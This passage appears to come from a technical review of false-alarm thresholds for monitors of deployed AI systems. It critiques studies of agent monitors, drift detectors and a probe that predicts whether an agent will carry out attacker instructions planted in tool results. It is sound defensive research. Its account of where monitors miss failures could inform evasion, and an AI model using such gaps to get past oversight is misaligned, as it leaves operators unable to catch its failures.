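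*Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming* (Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn, 2016) gives a semidefinite programme that computes the exact worst-case false-alarm probability for several metrics, among unimodal distributions with a given mean and covariance. The mode can differ from the mean. The method works when the no-alarm region has flat sides, such as the box formed by separate limits, but it doesn't cover the ellipsoid of the joint test.

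They also treat the inequalities of Chebyshev and Gauss as one family, in which a parameter a controls how quickly the density must fall along each line from the mode. Star-unimodality corresponds to a = N. For the joint test, the derivation above still works if a replaces N in the factor, which becomes (2/(a + 2))^(2/a). As a grows, the condition weakens until it allows every distribution, and the factor approaches 1. With a = 1, the factor would be 4/9 for any number of metrics, but the most likely distance along each line from the mean would have to be zero, and even for five normal metrics it is 2.

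Assuming unimodality lowers the separate limits more than it lowers the joint test's threshold. If each of the five metrics is unimodal by itself, the union bound gives 5 × 4/(9k²), so the limits for a 1% target fall from 22.4 to 14.9 standard deviations. The threshold for D falls only to 17.4. The joint test detected everything that separate limits based on the union bound did when unimodality was not assumed, but it now misses some large changes in a single metric that the separate limits detect, such as a tool-failure rate 16 standard deviations above its mean when the other metrics are as expected.

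An operator who can say in advance which weighted sum of the metrics would be harmful gains the most. If that sum is unimodal, its one-sided threshold falls from 9.9 to 6.6 standard deviations, however many metrics it combines.

All these unimodal thresholds assume the operator knows the true mean and covariance. *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* mentions unimodality as a possible way to improve its bound for an estimated baseline, but does not derive the improved bound.

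## Studies of monitors on AI systems and production data

Few published studies of AI monitors use a threshold with a proven false-alarm guarantee. Most set the threshold using the chi-square distribution, a rule of thumb or the scores of past normal runs, and several report far more false alarms than intended.

### Monitoring in practice

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications on monitoring machine-learning systems after deployment. They counted 36 company pages, preprints and similar sources among them, but did not cover large language models. To detect changes in the input data, 19 of the publications use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. Nine use the population stability index, which compares two histograms. Both usually look at one metric at a time.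 Only three publications use the Mahalanobis distance. (The review also lists a "Chebyshev distance", but this is the largest difference in any one coordinate and has nothing to do with the inequality.)

About 13% of the publications include an evaluation in industry. In at least four, engineers have to set the alarm thresholds by hand, and Naveed and colleagues recommend research on choosing them automatically.

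Monitoring seems to be even rarer in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that found only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals may monitor some of the others anyway, but Dolin and colleagues describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive. They want monitors with explicit guarantees on error rates, and propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount.

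Dolin and colleagues demand an explicit false-alarm guarantee. The Chebyshev threshold would provide one, but it is not among the eleven tests they list. Those tests compare a batch of new cases with a batch of old ones, so they can detect small changes that a test on a single reading would miss. Dolin and colleagues discuss only predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, not language models.

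### A chi-square threshold for AI agents

The monitor most like the one in the running example comes from *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, by the independent researcher Manish Shukla. It combines about 15 metrics of an AI agent into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, users' trust and economic impact, so N = 5. At each check it works as follows:

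1. Standardise each metric with its mean and standard deviation over the last 80 readings.
2. Combine the standardised metrics into the five scores.
3. Compare each score with a weighted average of its past values, in which recent values count more, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large.
4. Calculate D² for the five scores and raise an alarm if it exceeds 15.1, the chi-square threshold for a 1% target.

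Shukla simulated agents that modernise software, check data and draft credit-risk memos, and injected four kinds of anomaly: drift away from the assigned goal, unsafe answers, sudden drops in users' trust and jumps in cost. The table gives the average time to detect goal drift and the false-positive rate over ten runs. Its last column gives the false-positive rate when each method catches 95% of the anomalies.

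| Method | Detection time | False positives | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit for each metric | 12.3 s | 4.5% | 18.6% |
| Weighted averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 s | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| Full method | 5.6 s | 0.9% | 7.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance alone, with the same chi-square threshold, had a false-positive rate three times the target. Estimation error explains part of the excess, since the rate would be about 2.2% for jointly normal scores and a baseline of 80 earlier readings. Heavier tails or correlation between successive readings could account for the rest.

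The full method was both faster and more accurate than either of its two parts alone, which is hard to explain. If it raises an alarm whenever either part does, it cannot have fewer false positives than each part has alone. If it waits until both parts agree, it cannot be faster than either. Shukla therefore probably set the parts differently when testing them alone, so an operator can't tell from the comparison how much is gained by combining them. The full method catches 95% of anomalies only at a false-positive rate of 7.5%, so at the lower rate of 0.9% it presumably misses more than 5% of them.

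The Chebyshev threshold for the same target is 500, which would have guaranteed at most 1% false positives if the baseline had been correct. A much smaller increase would probably have been enough. If the scores were normal and the monitor only understated their covariance, raising the threshold from 15.1 to about 18.5 would reduce the false-positive rate from 3.1% to 1%. Even with the heavy-tailed t distribution of the previous section, a threshold of 32.9 would be enough.

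With a threshold of 500, the monitor would detect only very large anomalies, and it might be unable to raise an alarm at all. It updates its mean and covariance with the current reading before it calculates D², so if those estimates cover only the last 80 readings, D² cannot exceed 78.

### Injected and natural failures

A study like this can show that a monitor reacts to the anomalies its author had in mind, but not how often the monitor would raise false alarms in a real service, because the author also chose what normal behaviour looks like. Shukla also collected 8,400 events over two weeks from a production assistant for office workers, and two people independently labelled the anomalies with high agreement, but Shukla gives no separate results for these events.

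In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested monitors on 2,823 runs of AI agents, mostly small language models that used tools to complete a task. The paper also has a single author, but the agents were real and Dubey has published the data. Dubey caused failures on purpose, for example by making an agent repeat itself or by corrupting what a tool returned, and results for such failures may not carry over to natural ones. In nine sets of runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the agents stuck in a loop. It was much weaker at detecting corrupted content, catching at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

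Dubey then collected 30 runs without injected failures, at a setting that makes the model's output more random. Eleven of them failed. In three of those, the agent made up a figure, and the monitors caught only one of the three. When Dubey compared each failed run with each healthy one, the monitors gave the failed run the higher score in only 31% to 42% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and no choice of threshold can make up for that. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had given a final answer caught all seven runs that had stopped silently.

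The failures Dubey injected also favoured methods that accumulate evidence. One of the monitors combines a small recurrent network with a running sum of the network's prediction errors. Its detection rate was higher than that of a Mahalanobis distance calculated at each step, by 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained in the run after the failure and by 40 points when nine or more remained.

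### Rules of thumb and the size of a batch

Many monitors use a customary threshold instead of one calculated from a target false-alarm rate. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five detectors on US census data with 14 features, such as age and occupation. Each of the 30 simulated days used a random batch from the same data, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm for three of the detectors.

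| Batch size | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The population stability index divides a feature's values into bins. A bin that holds a share e of the old data and a share a of the new batch contributes (a − e) × ln(a/e), and the index is the sum over all bins. Singh used ten bins and the standard industry threshold of 0.2.

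This threshold does not depend on the batch size, which explains most of the false alarms. Without any drift, the index averages roughly 9/n for a batch of n cases, because n times the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom. For a batch of 50 the average is 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2, so at least one of the 14 features will exceed it nearly every day.

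For batches of 200, the chi-square approximation predicts practically no alarms in 30 days, but Singh observed 1.6 days with alarms. This is probably because small batches often miss the rare values of some features, such as uncommon countries of birth, and an empty bin adds a lot to the index. As with the assistant's severe incidents, rare values make the tail heavier than the approximation assumes. Markov's inequality gives a threshold that doesn't depend on the tail, as it does for D². For one feature, a 1% target and batches of 200, that threshold is about 4.5, compared with 0.11 from the chi-square distribution.

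Singh's other results contain puzzlingly few false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran on each of the 14 features with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the features were independent and one was enough to raise an alarm, there would be false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days, but Singh reports at most 0.4. Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features in a single test, which at 5% should give a false alarm on 1.5 of the 30 days. It averaged 0.18 over the ten batch sizes.

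Singh also ran these tests with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed rate by the number of features, and concluded that it greatly reduced false alarms. But the published figures with and without the correction are identical for every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected rate as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The software may have applied the correction in both cases, but that would not explain the low figure for maximum mean discrepancy, which needs only one test a day. The alarm rule was probably stricter than the one Singh describes. The evidence against using the population stability index on small batches is still convincing, but an operator should not rely on the low false-alarm rates reported for the other detectors.

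### When a false-alarm rate exceeds Chebyshev's bound

An operator can also use Chebyshev's inequality to check a baseline. If normal readings raise more alarms than the inequality allows under any distribution, and chance cannot explain the excess, the baseline's mean or covariance must be wrong.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of whom worked at the FDA, tried to detect medical images of the wrong kind before they reach an AI model. A neural network turned each image into a list of features, and the monitor calculated the Mahalanobis distance of these features from their mean over the training images. The team treated this distance as a single measurement, calculated its mean and standard deviation over the training images, and flagged any new image whose distance was more than three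 standard deviations from that mean.

If D were normally distributed, this rule would flag 0.27% of normal images. By Chebyshev's inequality, it can flag at most 1/9, or 11.1%, whatever the distribution of D. It flagged 15.1% of CT scans taken in the correct orientation. The 95% interval is 11% to 19%, so the excess over the bound could barely be explained by chance. But when the same team replaced the Mahalanobis distance with cosine similarity, one version flagged 17% of normal scans, with an interval of 13% to 21%, entirely above the bound.

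The training images were therefore a poor baseline for new ones. A network often fits its training images more closely than new ones, so the training images' distances are smaller and vary less. A higher threshold would have hidden this error. It is better to calculate the limits from normal images the network has not seen, as the split-conformal procedure does.

*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* contains a similar argument about computer-network data. If a detector raises more alerts than its model of the data allows, the model doesn't fit. An excess over Chebyshev's bound is stronger evidence of a wrong baseline, because heavy tails can't explain it.

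Zamzmi and colleagues had better results with chest X-rays. The rule flagged between 1.5% and 5.7% of the normal ones, depending on the network, and at least 90% of the images of other kinds. These false-alarm rates lie between the rate for a normal distribution and Chebyshev's bound, as expected for ordinary data with a reasonable baseline. With one network and the CT scans, the rule flagged only 0.1% of the normal images, but also only 0.3% of the images of other kinds. The distances from that network were similar for both kinds, so no threshold could separate them.

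The team also simulated 60 days with 100 CT scans a day, using cosine similarity. From day 31, the share of wrong images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. Three-standard-deviation limits on the daily average first raised an alarm on day 37, and a chart that adds up deviations did so within two days.

### Thresholds from past normal runs

Dubey's monitors score every step of a run and use a threshold that the run's highest score exceeds in only 5% of healthy validation runs. This is close to a rank threshold.

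On later runs the false-alarm rate was well above 5%. In one comparison it was 17% (11 of 63 healthy runs). In a replication at the more random setting it was 36%, even though Dubey had recalibrated the monitor on runs at that setting. The replication had only 55 runs, fewer than half of them healthy, so the threshold was bound to be imprecise. The false-alarm rate was highest, at 75%, when Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools. The monitor also ranked failures hardly better than chance in that test, but it ranked them well again after recalibration on the new model.

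Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem with monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations. The agent used tools whose results sometimes contained an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each case several times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor raised an alarm on any attempt in which the attack failed. Gao therefore took the highest score among each case's failed attacks and set the threshold at the fifth-largest of these scores from 100 calibration cases. If new cases came from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate would be below 8.9% with 95% confidence. It was 18.7% on 75 test cases, and 20% for two related monitors. Gao calculated that the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% occurring by chance was less than 1 in 500.

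The calibration and test cases involved different user tasks, so they were probably not exchangeable. Replacing the language model or giving the assistant new kinds of task would probably also make new cases not exchangeable with the calibration cases. WATCH adapts to some harmless changes, but Prinster and colleagues have not tested it on agents.

A Chebyshev threshold calculated from the same past runs would use the same outdated baseline. It leaves more room for error because it is higher, as with the seasonal shift of 10 units discussed earlier, but for agents it would be extremely high. Dubey's monitors use at least 43 measurements per step. With 43 measurements, a run of ten steps and a 5% chance of a false alarm in the whole run, the Chebyshev threshold for D² would be 43 × 10/0.05 = 8,600, while the chi-square threshold would be about 71.

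Gao requires 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most the target. For a 5% target, this takes at least 59 independent normal past cases. A second experiment, with an agent that operates business software in a browser, had only 23, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. An ordinary rank threshold has a weaker guarantee and would have needed only 19.

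A monitor with a valid threshold may still detect little. One of Gao's monitors ranked successful attack attempts above failed ones in 92% of pairs, but at the threshold for a 5% target it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. On a different task, predicting whether a language model would refuse a request, the best monitors caught 72% of refusals at the 5% threshold. Operators therefore need to measure the detection rate at the threshold the monitor will use.

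### Alarm fatigue

Staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. Engineers call this alarm fatigue, and Singh gives it as the main reason to study false alarms. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 publications and found only one with the stated goal of preventing it. None of the studies in this section measured how staff respond to alarms, but the false-alarm rates they report give an idea of the workload.

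Shukla's production logs contain 8,400 events, or 600 a day. If a monitor checked each event and had the false-positive rates from the simulation, fixed limits would produce 27 false alarms a day and the full method about five. A 1% target allows six a day. To get one false alarm a week, the operator would need a target of 0.024%, which would raise the Chebyshev threshold for D² to 21,000 and the chi-square threshold to about 24.

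Counting each step of a task as a separate check can make the workload from false alarms look much smaller than it is. Gao points out that if each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. Staff usually have to review the whole task, so the operator should set the target rate per task.

The staff need to know how many of the alarms are real, which depends on how often runs fail. In Dubey's comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. Nearly half of all the runs failed, so about three alarms in four were real. If only 1% of runs failed and the monitor's rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 33 would be real.

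A pooled false-alarm rate can also meet the target while the rate for one program exceeds it. With a 5% target, one of Gao's monitors raised false alarms in two of the 75 test cases, or 2.7%, but both came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14%. A team responsible only for the Slack tasks might soon lose trust in the monitor.

Some problems can be detected without a statistical threshold. Dubey wrote a program that recalculates each total an agent states from the tool results the agent received. In the same comparison, it caught 60% of failures, slightly more than the monitor, and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Dubey then tested it unchanged on 120 new runs, where it caught 54% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. With no false alarms in 127 healthy runs overall, the true false-alarm rate is below 2.4% with 95% confidence.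 Checks like this work only when the right answer follows from something the operator has recorded, so they can't replace a monitor of complaint or refusal rates. But they leave fewer failures for the monitor to catch, which makes a higher threshold easier to accept.

### Monitors with a threshold of N/α

None of the AI monitors described here sets its threshold for D² at N/α. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), for example, uses a "predefined threshold" for a filter that screens requests to a language model. The filter turns each request into a list of numbers, calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the average safe request and from the average unsafe one, and flags the request as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds this threshold.

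Hjort had proposed the same rule for map symbols, with the threshold for D² at N/α, where N is the number of dimensions and α is the target false-alarm rate. The guarantee still holds with several classes, because the software flags a symbol only if it is far from every class, including its own, and the probability of being that far from its own class is at most α. AdaptiveGuard could therefore use Hjort's threshold if the operator knew each class's mean and covariance. But a language model's internal representation often has hundreds of dimensions. With 768, a common size, and a 1% target, the Chebyshev threshold would be 76,800 and the chi-square threshold about 862.

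Monitors that use the threshold N/α come mainly from control engineering. Renganathan and colleagues proposed it for industrial plants. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) used it for a simulated robot arm with two joints, where the monitor compares sensor readings with predicted values. When a joint sensor froze in mid-movement, the controller detected the fault and stopped using the sensor within 60 milliseconds.

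Baioumy and colleagues apply the threshold to the distance D, but the inequality requires applying it to D². With two measurements (N = 2) and a target false-alarm rate of 1% (α = 0.01), their formula sets the threshold for D at 200, when √200 ≈ 14.1 would be enough. The false-alarm rate is still at most α, as they claim, but the higher threshold lowers the guaranteed limit to α²/N, or 0.005%, and makes the monitor far less sensitive than it needs to be.

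They also report detecting a camera fault that moved both coordinates by four standard deviations of the camera's noise. If the differences between observed and expected readings vary as much as that noise, the fault has a D of about 5.7, and even the correct Chebyshev threshold would detect it reliably only with a target false-alarm rate above 6%. Either they tolerated many false alarms or the differences varied less than the noise. They did not measure a false-alarm rate.

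None of these AI monitors uses the Chebyshev threshold N/α, so the studies contain no measured false-alarm rate or detection rate for it on an AI system. Little can be inferred from this about what companies do, since few publish their alarm thresholds. Nor does it show that the guarantee fails, because researchers with hundreds of past runs have good reason to prefer a rank threshold, and others may use their software's default.

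These studies also do not report how the safety metrics of a deployed language model vary together on normal days, which would show how far above 15.1 the threshold for five metrics needs to be. Shukla's anonymised production logs are public, so other researchers could start by counting how often D² exceeds 15.1 among the events labelled normal. If nearly all 8,400 events are normal and they are independent, the estimate of a true 1% rate would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The logs would be too short to check a target rate of 0.01%, because on average fewer than one event would exceed the correct threshold.
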